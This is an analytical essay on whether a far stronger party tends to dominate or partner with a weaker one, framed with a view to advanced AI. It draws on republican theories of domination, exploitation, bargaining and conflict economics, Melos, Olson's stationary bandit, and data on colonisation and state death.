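# When One Side Is Far Stronger: Domination, Partnership and the Historical Evidence, from Colonial Conquest to Advanced AI

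## What counts as domination and what counts as partnership

When an empire meets a people without guns, or a trading company settles on the coast of a kingdom that has no navy, the stronger side sometimes kills the weaker or drives it out. Sometimes it puts the weaker to work, rules it, or trades with it for centuries on terms that both accept. The question is whether a far stronger party usually dominates a far weaker one or becomes its partner. The view that power decides the outcome is as old as Thucydides, and David Hume gave it a philosophical form. Testing it against history requires counting and comparing cases.

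A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the likelihood of a new one. Each case needs a label, and the estimate depends heavily on how the labels are defined. Suppose a people live under a foreign governor, eat better than their grandparents did and have no vote. A historian who reserves "domination" for cruelty will leave them out of the count, while one who uses it for any rule without consent will include them. "Partnership" has the same problem. If it means any signed agreement, it includes agreements signed with warships in the harbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports a thought experiment in which Columbus sails around the margins of the Americas, with all his power to destroy, but never lands. Philosophers disagree about whether that would still be a history of European domination, and a historian who doesn't decide will count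 cases inconsistently.

### What makes one side stronger

A power asymmetry exists when one party can inflict large losses on the other, which can inflict only small losses in return. It can come from force, wealth, knowledge, organisation or the other side's need. These sources often occur together, but strength is not a single quantity, because a party can be weak in one and strong in another.

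Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, distinguishes the power someone has in a single encounter from the power a lasting social order gives. In one version of the mugger case, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber has all the force for a few minutes, but the courts, patrols and neighbours back the slaveholder, and after the encounter others are again free to hunt the robber and sell him. Someone can also have greater knowledge without the other advantages. In the Persuasion interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the philosopher Philip Pettit recalls a stock figure of Roman thought, the slave who can easily outwit a gullible master but is still a slave. Wealth without force may even be a liability, since it gives armed neighbours a reason to attack.

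A small force whose members can rely on one another may be stronger in practice than a population a hundred times its size whose members cannot. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines three masters and one slave. It takes any two masters to overpower the slave, so the danger to the slave depends on whether two of them will act together. Students in a lecture hall could likewise throw out the professor, but professors don't worry about this because no student can count on the others to join in. Frank Lovett, a political theorist who often writes with Pettit, calls a group that has solved this coordination problem, or is about to, a "latent team".

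Whether one party's need leaves it open to exploitation depends on what else is available. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), which Alan Wertheimer wrote with Matt Zwolinski, cites Robert Goodin's four conditions for a dependence that someone can exploit. The relation must be asymmetrical, the weaker party must need a resource that the stronger supplies, the weaker party must depend on that particular supplier for it, and the supplier must be free to give or withhold it. A second supplier is therefore enough to end the dependence, even if the need is just as great.

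The stronger party can also need the weaker one. Leverage is the weaker party's ability to withhold something the stronger party needs or to harm it. For example, a coastal people with no guns may have the only pilots who know the reefs.

### Power that nobody uses

Pettit is the best-known modern defender of a "republican" idea of freedom with Roman roots, on which a free person is one who has no master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is the power to interfere at will. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) treat freedom as a matter of degree. An agent is free in a choice to the extent that no other agent has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it.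 Agents may be individuals or suitably organised groups, so the idea extends to states and companies. Pettit insists that when older writers spoke of "arbitrary" power, they meant unchecked power, whether the interference was right or wrong. This is useful to historians, who can establish that a governor answered to nobody without first settling whether he governed well.

The standard illustration of domination without interference is the kindly master. He has no wish to interfere, so his slave does more or less as he pleases, but only by permission, because this lasts only while the master stays well disposed. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire staff for speaking out at election time but lets them say what they like. They too speak by permission. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit borrows Isaiah Berlin's image of freedom as a set of open doors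 and adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who can shut them.

On this account, good intentions cannot end domination, because only a check from outside the stronger party's own will can do so. The check need not be perfect. Pettit's rule of thumb is that people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A stronger party therefore dominates when it can set the terms unchecked, whether or not it uses that power harshly. It can dominate even while showing restraint, which means giving up a gain it could have taken by force, as a kindly master does.

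Niko Kolodny has proposed a rival notion, subordination, which suits this subject less well. As Pettit describes it, subordination holds only between individual people, so it excludes peoples and companies. It also requires those people to use, endorse or submit to the difference in power, so the stronger party could end it by declining to use or endorse its power.

Pettit's account has a serious difficulty of its own, because interference is always possible. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, point out that some person or group might always seize the state and gain nearly absolute power over every citizen. This risk can be reduced but never eliminated. If the mere possibility of unchecked interference takes freedom away, however improbable the interference is, then no one is ever free to do anything, and the word "dominated" no longer distinguishes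 slaves from citizens. Carter and Shnayderman prefer to weigh each possible interference by the probability that it would happen if the person tried to act. They accept that this makes a slave considerably free if her master is almost certain never to interfere, but they cite the liberal reply that such masters are highly unrealistic.

Lovett and Pettit reply that probability matters in their account too, but they hold the stronger party's ill will fixed and consider how likely the protection is to work. In an invented example, a slaveholder wants to interfere in one year out of a hundred, and nothing can stop him. A neighbour wants to interfere in one year out of fifty, and the law stops him half the time. The annual risk of interference is 1 percent in both cases, so the probability measure rates them the same. Pettit's measure distinguishes them because the slave has no protection, while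 the neighbour's potential victim has some.

Pettit seems to be right about relations between peoples, because those relations outlast the people who run them. Governors go home, heirs inherit, or someone finds gold, so the kindness of the first generation is a poor guide to the conduct of the third. But the objection still matters. If domination is a capacity, a far stronger party will dominate almost by definition unless something checks it, and the result of a survey that recorded only the capacity would be settled in advance. A survey therefore also has to record, separately, what the stronger party did with its power and what, if anything, stood in its way.

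### What the stronger party takes

The stronger party's actions depend first on what it wants. In displacement, it wants what the weaker party occupies, usually land, and has no use for the weaker party's work, so it removes or destroys the occupants. In extraction, it takes labour or output by force, and therefore keeps the weaker party alive and working. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the weaker party vanished overnight and left everything behind. This would ruin a planter who lives off forced labour, but it would give a settler the pasture he wanted.

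The difference matters a good deal to the weaker party's chances of survival. A ruler who expects to take from the same people year after year has what economists call an encompassing interest, a stake in their future output. He profits more from limited taking than from plunder, and he cares about their harvests, though only because he gains from them.

Exploitation is a broader notion and does not require force. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of their weak position, and Wertheimer argues that this can happen even in a deal from which both sides gain. In his example, a hardware store owner raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 during an unexpected blizzard, and a customer for whom the shovel is worth more than $30 that day buys it. The customer is better off than with no sale, but $15 worse off than with a fair one. Wertheimer calls this mutually advantageous exploitation,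 meaning that both sides gain although only one is exploited. Some writers reserve the word "exploitation" for deals that harm the victim. Wertheimer replies that this only changes the vocabulary, because we would still have to explain what is wrong with the shovel sale.

It is hard to say what makes such a deal unfair, and an uneven split of the gains is not a reliable test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), in its 2022 revision, describes a worker who produces $10 an hour, needs $2 to subsist and gets $3. The employer keeps $7 of the $8 that the job creates above subsistence, which seems to explain why the deal is unfair. But the entry also describes a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets about 99.9 percent of the gains, so an even-split rule would make the hiker the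 exploiter. Wertheimer's own standard is the price that a competitive market would set if neither side were under special pressure. This works well enough for the hiker, but it helps much less when a people faces the only foreign buyer it has ever met, because there is no market from which to read the price.

So exploitation is a poor way to divide the historical cases into domination and partnership. It can occur in real partnerships too, and people will often disagree about whether a given deal was exploitative even when they know all the facts.

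### Two tests

Two other questions are easier to test against evidence: whether the weaker party is better off than if the two had never met, and whether it can refuse or contest the terms. A relation is a partnership if both parties are better off by that measure and the weaker one can refuse or contest the terms. The two questions are independent, so there are four combinations, each illustrated here with an invented case.

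| | The weaker party can refuse or contest the terms | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Better off than if they had never met** | *Partnership.* An island sells timber to a mainland state with fifty times its ships. When the price drops, the island stops deliveries until it rises again. | *Domination, with good treatment.* A foreign governor brings a valley clinics and roads. People live longer than before. No petition of theirs has ever changed an order. |
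| **Worse off** | *A negotiated deal under threat.* Raiders demand 40 sacks of grain a year. The town has walls and could hold out, so it bargains them down to 15 and signs. Before they came it paid nothing. | *Domination, with loss.* Soldiers march the adults of a village to a mine and keep them there. |

The walled town is not quite under domination, because the raiders had to move, but it is not a partner either. Treaties of this kind are common, and a scheme with only two categories would have to force them into one or the other.

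Refusal counts only if the weaker party could survive it. If the town had no walls and the alternative to signing was a massacre, its signature would not count and the case would move one column to the right. Contesting the terms means being able to change them against the stronger party's wishes, whether through a court, a strike or an ally. A hearing that the stronger party may ignore does not qualify. When Pettit began teaching in America, he tells Persuasion, he was shocked at his own power over students, and he promised that if they ever felt he had treated them unfairly, an independent examiner would look at it. The outside examiner was a check on his power, whereas a promise to mark kindly would only have been restraint. Pettit also rejects the idea that a contract makes acceptable whatever happens under it, perhaps years after the signing. For the same reason, a relationship that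 began with a free signature must keep passing the test as it goes on.

It is harder to compare a party's welfare with what this report calls the no-interaction baseline, which is how well off that party would have been had the two never met. The baseline can't be observed, so it has to be estimated. Conditions just before contact are not enough to establish it, because the weaker party might later have grown richer alone or been conquered by someone else. The result also depends on whose welfare is measured, since a chief may profit from a trade that ruins the villages. Pettit holds that the domination of a group matters through its effect on the individuals in it, and it is sensible to judge gains and losses the same way.

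The economist John Roemer devised a similar test. In his feudal case, lords exploit serfs if the serfs would be better off withdrawing from the society with their own land and labour, and the lords would be worse off as a result. But his test starts from the present, since the serfs withdraw with what they have now. A people that has already lost its land might gain nothing by withdrawing today and still be far worse off than if the strangers had never come.

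### Why a peaceful agreement can leave one side poorer

The terms of a bargain depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party is left with if they fail to agree, rather than on the no-interaction baseline. The two are much the same when strangers haggle over a phone, because if they can't agree, each leaves with what they brought. The exploitation entry uses this case to explain the solution John Nash proposed in 1950. The seller will take no less than $100 and the buyer will pay no more than $200, which leaves $100 of gain to divide. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains largest. If each dollar matters equally to both, that is a price of $150, where each side gains $50 and the product is 2,500. At $130, the gains are $30 and $70, and the product is 2,100.

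In the entry's next version of the story, the seller is on holiday, a burglar has emptied her hotel room, and she needs money immediately. With more time she might have got as much as $1,000 for the phone, but now she will accept very little, so the Nash price falls. The calculation takes her situation as given and does not consider how she came to be in it.

Now suppose that the buyer is also the burglar. A valley grows 100 sacks of grain a year and has never had dealings with anyone, so its no-interaction baseline is 100. A much stronger neighbour arrives. If they reach no agreement the neighbour raids, which leaves the valley with 40 sacks and brings the neighbour 20, the rest going up in smoke or on the cost of the expedition. Those are the disagreement points. Both sides can do better with a tribute, since any figure between 20 and 60 sacks beats a raid for both of them. Write $Y$ for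 the grain to be divided, $d_w$ for what the weaker side has if talks fail and $d_s$ for what the stronger side has. If each sack matters equally to both, Nash's solution gives the weaker side

$$w = \frac{Y + d_w - d_s}{2} = \frac{100 + 40 - 20}{2} = 60.$$

The valley hands over 40 sacks and keeps 60, and nobody is hurt. The elders sign willingly, and they are right to, because the agreement leaves them 20 sacks better off than a raid would. But they are still 40 sacks worse off than if the neighbour had never come. The formula uses the number 100 only as the size of the harvest, which happens to equal what they would have had without the neighbour.

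Real contact often brings gains too, but they help less than one might expect. If the neighbour's iron tools raise the harvest to 130 sacks and the disagreement points do not change, the valley ends up with 75. The harvest would have to reach 180 for the valley to get back to the 100 sacks it started with. Leverage can help more. Suppose the valley builds walls, so that a raid would leave it with 70 sacks and bring the neighbour nothing. With the old harvest of 100, it now keeps 85 and hands over 15. The town in the table got its terms the same way.

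None of this strictly requires a threat. A trading company might buy a valley's grain at a good price and sell it cheap cloth until the last loom has rotted and the old customers have gone elsewhere, and then cut what it pays for the grain. The valley's people will accept the lower price because they have no other way to clothe themselves. Every sale was voluntary, yet the valley may now be poorer than if the company had never come, because the trade has left its people without alternatives.

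Disagreement points also change as one side grows stronger. Suppose that a generation later the neighbour raids more efficiently, and a raid would leave the valley with 10 sacks and bring the neighbour 60. The same formula now gives the valley 25 sacks instead of 60. Foreseeing this, the elders could ask on the first day for a promise that the tribute will stay at 40. The neighbour might make that promise sincerely, but once it is strong enough to demand more, only its own will holds it to 40. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later, which is known as the commitment problem. Elders who understand this may prefer to fight at once, while fighting would still leave the valley with 40 sacks.

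## Why a stronger party would take instead of trade

Melos, a small Aegean island that Spartans had settled, wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers, and its envoys offered terms before the fighting began. Thucydides reports the talks in his history of the war, but he was in exile at the time and reconstructed his speeches, so the dialogue is better evidence of how he thought an empire reasons than of what anyone said.

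The envoys refuse to discuss justice, which they say applies only where neither side can overpower the other. Otherwise, they say, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians ask how serving Athens could be as good for them as ruling would be for Athens. The envoys answer that Melos would escape the worst and Athens would gain by not destroying it, which is the tribute bargain from the valley example. The Melians offer neutrality instead, but the envoys reject it because Athens's other subjects would see it as weakness. They add that rule by the stronger is a law of nature, which they did not invent and which the Melians would also follow if they had the power. The Melians trusted in the gods and Sparta, and refused to submit. Sparta sent no help. After a siege that lasted into the winter, the town surrendered, and the Athenians killed the men, sold the women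 and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island.

*Of Justice*, a section of Hume's *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. Hume imagines a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thinks humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only by their masters' permission, and compassion would be the only check on those masters. His reason is that justice exists because it is useful. Rules of property would serve no purpose, and would lapse, if goods were so abundant that nobody had to divide them or so scarce that most people would die whatever they did. He argues that the rules would also serve no purpose for a party that loses nothing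 by ignoring them.

Hume is writing about what the strong owe, while the Athenian envoys are predicting what the strong will do. But if Hume is right, a far stronger party lacks the ordinary motive for keeping to the rules, which makes the envoys' prediction more plausible. He is careful about which cases qualify. He includes human superiority over animals, but says the superiority of Europeans over American Indians merely "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position, and that Europeans then threw off justice and even humanity. He also says that men in many nations hold women in something like slavery and have the force to continue if they stay united, but that women commonly manage to break up the alliance.

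Neither text lists its assumptions. The general argument needs five:

1. The stronger party can take what it wants at low cost.
2. Taking pays it more than trading would.
3. No rival, escape route or third party stands in its way.
4. It cares too little about the weaker party to hold back.
5. Its promises do not bind it.

If all five are true, the stronger party takes, and signing an agreement does not help. But each can be false, and economists have worked out in some detail what happens when one is.

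### Whether taking is cheap

Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position through conflict because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. One would otherwise expect the strong to grow stronger with every fight.

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas work through a version of the model in their survey *Economics of Conflict*. Two sides have resources $R_1$ and $R_2$. Each spends some of its resources on fighting, $G_1$ or $G_2$, and uses the rest to produce goods. Everything that the two produce goes into a common pool, and they split the pool according to how hard each fights:

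$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}$$

Here $p_1$ is the first side's share, and $m$ measures how decisive fighting is, meaning how strongly a lead in effort turns into a lead in results. Spending more on fighting wins a larger share of a smaller pool. When both sides are equally good at producing and neither runs out of resources, they end up spending the same amount:

$$G_1 = G_2 = \frac{m}{m+1}\cdot\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}$$

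So they also get the same share, although one started richer. This happens only if the poorer side has more than $m/(m+2)$ of the richer side's resources, which is one third when $m = 1$. Below that, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still gets a smaller share.

The table gives three solutions of the model with $m = 1$ and 200 units in total. If neither side could take anything from the other, each would produce as many goods as it has resources.

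| Starting resources | Spent on fighting | Goods produced | Each side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 |
| 198 and 2 | 18 and 2 | 180 | 162 and 18 |
| 100 and 100, but the first side's weapons are 100 times as effective | 9 and 91 | 100 | 91 and 9 |

A side that starts with one percent of the resources ends with ten percent of the goods, nine times what it could have produced in peace. Wealth alone therefore doesn't make taking easy, and it may mostly attract raiders. Better weapons have a very different effect. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) models them with a term that gives one side an edge at equal effort. With a hundredfold edge, the weaker side spends 91 of its 100 units on resistance and keeps 9. Greater decisiveness also favours the richer side, but Hirshleifer finds that side gains ground only when decisiveness is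 high enough.

But even the better-armed side ends with 91, compared with 100 under secure peace, because its victim has almost stopped producing. This result depends on the two sides fighting repeatedly. A conqueror who wins and then confiscates the losers' weapons has to fight only once, and the losers can then go back to their fields. The paradox of power therefore protects poorer peoples who can fight back with similar weapons. It gives much less protection to people facing weapons they can't match, and none to Hume's creatures, whose resistance has no effect.

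### Plunder, taxes and trade

A party that can easily take might still do better by trading, since each side usually has something the other values more. But UCLA's *Jack Hirshleifer* summarizes his finding that peace does not become systematically more likely when the two sides' work is more valuable in combination. Larger joint gains also mean there is more to seize.

The stronger party does behave differently when it expects to come back next year. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including White Wolf's sizeable roving band. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits, even though he robbed them continually and a roving bandit would soon have left.

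Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect robbers to take whatever they produce will produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share of the harvest, and his victims will plant again because they keep the rest. He also gains from stopping murders and building roads, because both raise output and therefore his tax revenue. If he takes a third of all income, he will spend on such improvements until the last dollar he spends raises total income by three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle rather than a wolf hunting elk.

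Olson's ruler raises the tax until a higher rate would bring in less revenue, and he stops only for that reason. Imagine that a territory produces 100 sacks of grain with no tax and one sack less for every percentage point of tax. At 50 percent it produces 50 sacks and the ruler gets 25. At 60 percent it produces 40 and he gets 24, so he stays at 50 percent. His subjects keep 25 sacks, compared with 100 if they were untaxed. According to Olson, the Bourbon kings of France, the Habsburg kings of Spain and the later Roman Empire taxed at the revenue-maximizing rate.

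Whether a ruler prefers taxing to plunder depends on how much he values the future. Suppose that plunder yields 100 in the first period and 10 in every period after that, because people no longer bother to produce much. Taxing yields 40 every period. The ruler's discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit next period is worth to him today. Write $S$ for the first plunder, $s$ for what plunder yields later and $T$ for the tax. Taxing is at least as good when

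$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and collecting terms gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s} = \frac{100-40}{100-10} \approx 0.67.$$

With a discount factor of $\delta = 0.9$, taxing is worth 400 to the ruler and plunder 190, so the ruler does better by taxing, but at $\delta = 0.5$ taxing is worth only 80 and plunder 110. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's logic to AI and derives the general condition under which taxing is worth more than plunder.

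A ruler's patience depends on his chance of keeping power as well as on his temperament. A ruler who cares about next year as much as this year, but has a 40 percent chance of losing his throne before it comes, has a discount factor of 0.6 and should plunder. Olson likewise argues that a ruler who expects to be gone soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes he could still collect on it. This makes governors on short postings and kings facing rebellion dangerous, even if they are decent men.

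The protection is also narrow, because nothing in these numbers gives the ruler a reason to trade. If buying the same goods at a fair price would gain him 8 a period, he would do better by taxing at every discount factor, since taxing brings him 40. Thompson assumes that taxing brings in more than trading, but this can be false. Tax collectors and garrisons cost money, and people who expect payment may produce much more than people who expect a tax. If trade brought the ruler 45 a period, a patient ruler would trade out of self-interest, but he could switch to taxing if garrisons became cheaper.

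The problem is more serious when the stronger party can replace the people it robs. In the example, plunder yields only 10 in later periods because nobody else is there to work. If the ruler can bring in settlers who will pay him 50 a period, plunder yields 100 now and 50 afterwards, which beats taxing the original inhabitants at 40 however patient he is. Patience then makes the weaker party worse off, because a patient ruler gives more weight to what the settlers will pay. Athens had 500 colonists ready for Melos. Olson adds that subjugating hunter-gatherers is rarely profitable, since captives produce too little above their own subsistence to cover the cost of guarding them. This saves them from slavery, but it also gives a stronger neighbour who wants their land little reason to keep them there.

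All of this assumes the ruler wants as much revenue as possible. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts this in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), citing Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not behave like profit-maximisers. Both held power for decades, and famines under their rule killed millions of the people whose output they lived on. Olson allows for rulers who spend their takings on armies and prestige, but such rulers still want their subjects to be productive. A ruler who wants to remake society may be willing to lose both the revenue and the people, so an encompassing interest gives a ruler reason for moderation only to the extent that revenue is his goal.

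### Exit, rivals and payment in advance

A ruler can take only from people who stay. If a family produces 100, a neighboring ruler takes 25, and the family would lose 5 by moving, the local ruler can take at most 30 before the family is better off leaving. This limit holds even if he has overwhelming force and would otherwise have taken 40. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which rulers compete by stealing less. The competition breaks down if the rulers agree not to compete, if one of them is far stronger than the rest, or if the people can't move. Farmers are less protected by it because leaving means giving up their land.

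Third parties can also help the weaker side if doing so is worth it to them. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that an ally looks for clear superiority in force before it acts, and correctly predicted that Sparta would not cross a sea that Athens controlled.

Refusing to deal with a robber works if the robber has to stay put and the victims can leave. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) cites medieval merchants, who could stop visiting a ruler who had cheated them, but it focuses on the opposite situation, where only the strong can travel. In the later nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen went from the Angolan coast to villages around the upper Zambezi and Kasai rivers to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and usually had better weapons than the villagers, because the middlemen were the only suppliers of firearms to the interior.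 The villages were mostly unfortified, and no government had authority over both sides. A boycott was useless because a caravan could take what it wanted from people who refused to sell, then leave for the coast.

Leeson argues that the villagers responded by taking the caravan's goods on credit and paying for them later in ivory and rubber. A village that kept a large stock of ivory and rubber risked being attacked, while one that produced only enough to live on had little worth stealing. A caravan arriving at such a village could take the little there was, go elsewhere, or hand over its own goods in exchange for ivory and rubber that the villagers would collect later. If it gave them credit, it had a reason to leave them alive and working so that they could repay it. The villagers had a reason to repay because the caravan could come back and seize what they had.

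Thompson formalises this too. Suppose the completed trade brings the caravan a gain of 30 after a wait, but it could earn 15 at once by going elsewhere. It will pay in advance if a unit received after the wait is worth at least half a unit today. Unlike Olson's ruler, the caravan needs no long-term stake in the village, and a single deal is enough. The villagers, though weaker, also demanded and collected tribute from the traders who came through, which Leeson interprets as a premium for the risk of dealing with them.

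Trade on credit is the best case in theory for trade without equal strength, because the weaker side has real leverage in being able to withhold work it has not yet done. Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, some of them traders, and the same reports describe plenty of robbery. One traveller, Verney Lovett Cameron, wrote that caravans "profited by rapine and robbery" where people had no guns. Credit also protects only goods that do not exist yet, such as untapped rubber. A stronger party can still seize the land and the villagers. Keeping the storehouse empty did not protect villagers from the middlemen who went on buying and selling slaves after Portugal banned the trade in Angola in 1836.

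### Whether compassion is enough

Hume thought only compassion would protect the weaker creatures he imagined, but how much it protects them depends on what the stronger party stands to gain. Suppose that by taking something, the stronger party would gain 2 and the weaker party would lose 50. The stronger party won't take it if it gives the other's losses a twentieth of the weight of its own gains, because a twentieth of 50 is 2.5. If it would gain 40 instead, the weight has to be above four fifths. Few people care that much about strangers, although experiments where one person decides how to divide money with another do find some generosity. Mild goodwill therefore protects people fairly well when the strong hardly want their possessions, but poorly when they live on land with gold.

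Compassion among members of the stronger group may also weaken its ability to dominate. In Hume's example, men have the force to maintain their tyranny over women only "when united", and ties between individual men and women keep breaking that unity. An empire needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and some of them may refuse. But the men and women in Hume's example live together and depend on one another every day, while conquerors from across an ocean usually have no such ties to the conquered at the start.

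### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

Fighting destroys things, so there is nearly always some division that both sides would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gives is that each side has private information about its strength and reasons to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which the valley's elders faced as their neighbour grew stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that many such problems arise from a large and rapid shift in power. The weakening side will fight if it expects to lose more by waiting than it could gain from the best deal on offer now.

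Numbers for the valley show how this works. It harvests 100 sacks a year. If it fights this year, the matter is settled for good and it has 40 sacks a year from then on, while its neighbour gets 20 and the rest is lost. If it waits, the neighbour will be strong enough next year to leave it with 25. The valley's discount factor is 0.9. Fighting is then worth

$$\frac{40}{1-0.9} = 400.$$

The most that the neighbour can offer for peace this year is to take nothing at all. Next year it will demand its 75 sacks. Accepting is worth

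$$100 + \frac{0.9 \times 25}{1-0.9} = 325.$$

So the elders fight, even though the neighbour is asking for nothing. A permanent agreement that left the valley 60 sacks a year would be worth 600 to the valley and would give the neighbour 40 a year, instead of the 20 it gets from war. Both would sign if the agreement were binding. If the shift in power were smaller and left the valley 35 sacks a year from next year on, accepting would be worth 415 and the elders would keep the peace.

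The same reasoning applies to a stronger party that fears the weaker one is catching up. It may attack while it still has the advantage, because the weaker party can't credibly promise to stay weak or to be gentle later. Thucydides thought the real cause of the Peloponnesian War was Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

A promise doesn't always need outside enforcement. Olson's patient ruler will keep a promise to tax at 40 percent because he would lose more than he gained by breaking it. But that may change if he falls ill, or if his heir needs money for a war. Olson expects autocracies to perform well for a generation at most, since succession is so uncertain. Skaperdas and Vaidya likewise argue that states which relied on the ruler personally had trouble making long-term commitments, whereas laws and divided powers let modern states make reasonably credible ones. Thompson notes that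 rulers have sometimes accepted limits on themselves so that their subjects would invest more. But such limits are credible only if someone has the power to enforce them, and people facing a foreign conqueror seldom have anyone on their side who does.

### What the argument really depends on

The stronger party's promises are somewhat reliable if a rival, a court or an armed population can punish it for breaking them. Otherwise, they are only as reliable as its current interest in keeping them. The claim that promises do not bind therefore adds less than it seems to, and the argument depends mostly on two conditions, that taking requires little effort or loss and that nothing outside the stronger party's own will prevents it. When both are true, the stronger party can set the terms unchecked, which is all that domination requires.

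How the stronger party treats its subjects then depends on what profits it and how it feels about them. An impatient ruler plunders, while a patient one taxes his subjects unless he can replace them with people who pay more. A compassionate ruler may take less or nothing, but he can change his mind, like Pettit's kindly master. The envoys at Melos therefore had better reason to predict that the strong will rule wherever they can than to predict massacre, and they did first offer to let Melos pay tribute.

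Olson makes a sound case that people are better off under a settled bandit than under roving ones. But for a people that already had peace under its own chiefs, the relevant comparison is with life under those chiefs. If they used to produce 100 and keep all of it, and a foreign ruler now takes 40 percent, output has to rise to about 167 before they are as well off as before. A ruler who brings order to a war zone might raise output that much, but one who conquers a peaceful country probably won't. In either case, his subjects can't refuse the tax or get it changed.

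## Counting the cases: how often the stronger side prevailed

The claim that a far stronger party usually dominates a weaker one is a claim about a proportion. Testing it would require a list of encounters between very unequal parties, including those where nothing memorable happened. It would also require a measure of each side's strength before the outcome and a consistent way of classifying the result. Nobody has put together such a list. The nearest substitutes are scholars' counts of colonised countries, vanished states and lopsided wars.

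### The countries that Europe colonised

In their 2012 working paper *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein studied which non-European countries Western Europe colonised, and when. Their sample is 111 present-day countries, home to about 95 percent of people outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them, or 83 percent.

Many cases depend on the coding rules. A country counts as colonised if a Western European power held most of its present territory at some time between 1462 and 1945. Indirect rule counts, but a "sphere of influence" does not. Colonisation begins in the first year in which a colonial power effectively ruled at least a fifth of the territory, so a coastal fort alone is not enough.

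Ethiopia counts as colonised because Italy occupied it in 1936, although the occupation lasted only five years and Ethiopia had beaten an Italian army in 1896. Korea and Taiwan count as never colonised because the empire that ruled them until 1945 was Japanese. Seven countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia also count as never colonised, because their rulers were Russian. When Ertan and colleagues dropped or recoded most of the doubtful cases, their conclusions about causes barely changed. The proportion of countries colonised is more sensitive to these choices. If rule by any foreign empire counted, those nine countries would be included and the share would rise from 83 to 91 percent. Cape Verde and Mauritius are among the 92 countries counted as colonised, but both were uninhabited when Europeans settled them, so there was no weaker party to dominate. China is among the 19 counted as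 never colonised, although after the Opium Wars foreign powers dictated its tariffs and tried their own citizens on Chinese soil.

The 83 percent also accumulated over almost five centuries. A country with a constant 0.37 percent chance of colonisation each year would have an 83 percent chance of losing its independence at some point in 475 years, but a 96 percent chance of staying independent through any given decade. Anyone who says that the strong "usually" take over should therefore specify the time period.

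The study is more informative about which countries escaped colonisation. Ertan and colleagues use three measures of early development: an index of the technology in use in 1500, an index of how long and how fully states had governed the territory by then, and the time since its people began living mainly from farming. They compare the averages for countries colonised before Britain took Hong Kong in 1842, countries colonised later, and countries never colonised.

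| Average | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| State history up to 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Years of farming by 2000 | 3,100 | 4,100 | 7,000 |

With geography and disease held constant, an extra thousand years of farming was associated with about 30 percent lower odds of colonisation. A longer state history and more advanced technology were also associated with lower odds, though the evidence for each is weaker. Countries far from Europe by sea, or far from the equator, were also more likely to escape colonisation. Malaria delayed colonisation but did not reliably prevent it. Geography and disease together are considerably better predictors of which countries escaped than the three development measures, so strength only partly explains the outcome.

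In the published version of *Who was colonized and when?* (2016), Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman report that the effects of early development hold up better across samples than those of geography and disease. But *Land productivity and colonization* (2022), which covers 136 countries, finds that several factors from the earlier literature lose statistical significance once land productivity is included. If that is right, colonization depended on what Europeans wanted as well as on what the inhabitants could defend.

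Measuring development in 1500 avoids inferring strength from the outcome, because nearly all the conquests came later. But the measures cover only one side, and they were nearly four centuries old when European armies marched into the African interior in the 1880s. We can't use them to work out how large the gap was when the two sides met.

### The states that disappeared

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted states instead of modern countries. In *State Death*, she reports that about half of the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) found that conquest and occupation almost stopped ending states after 1945. She also found that the relationship between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous", which counts against the view that power decides the outcome.

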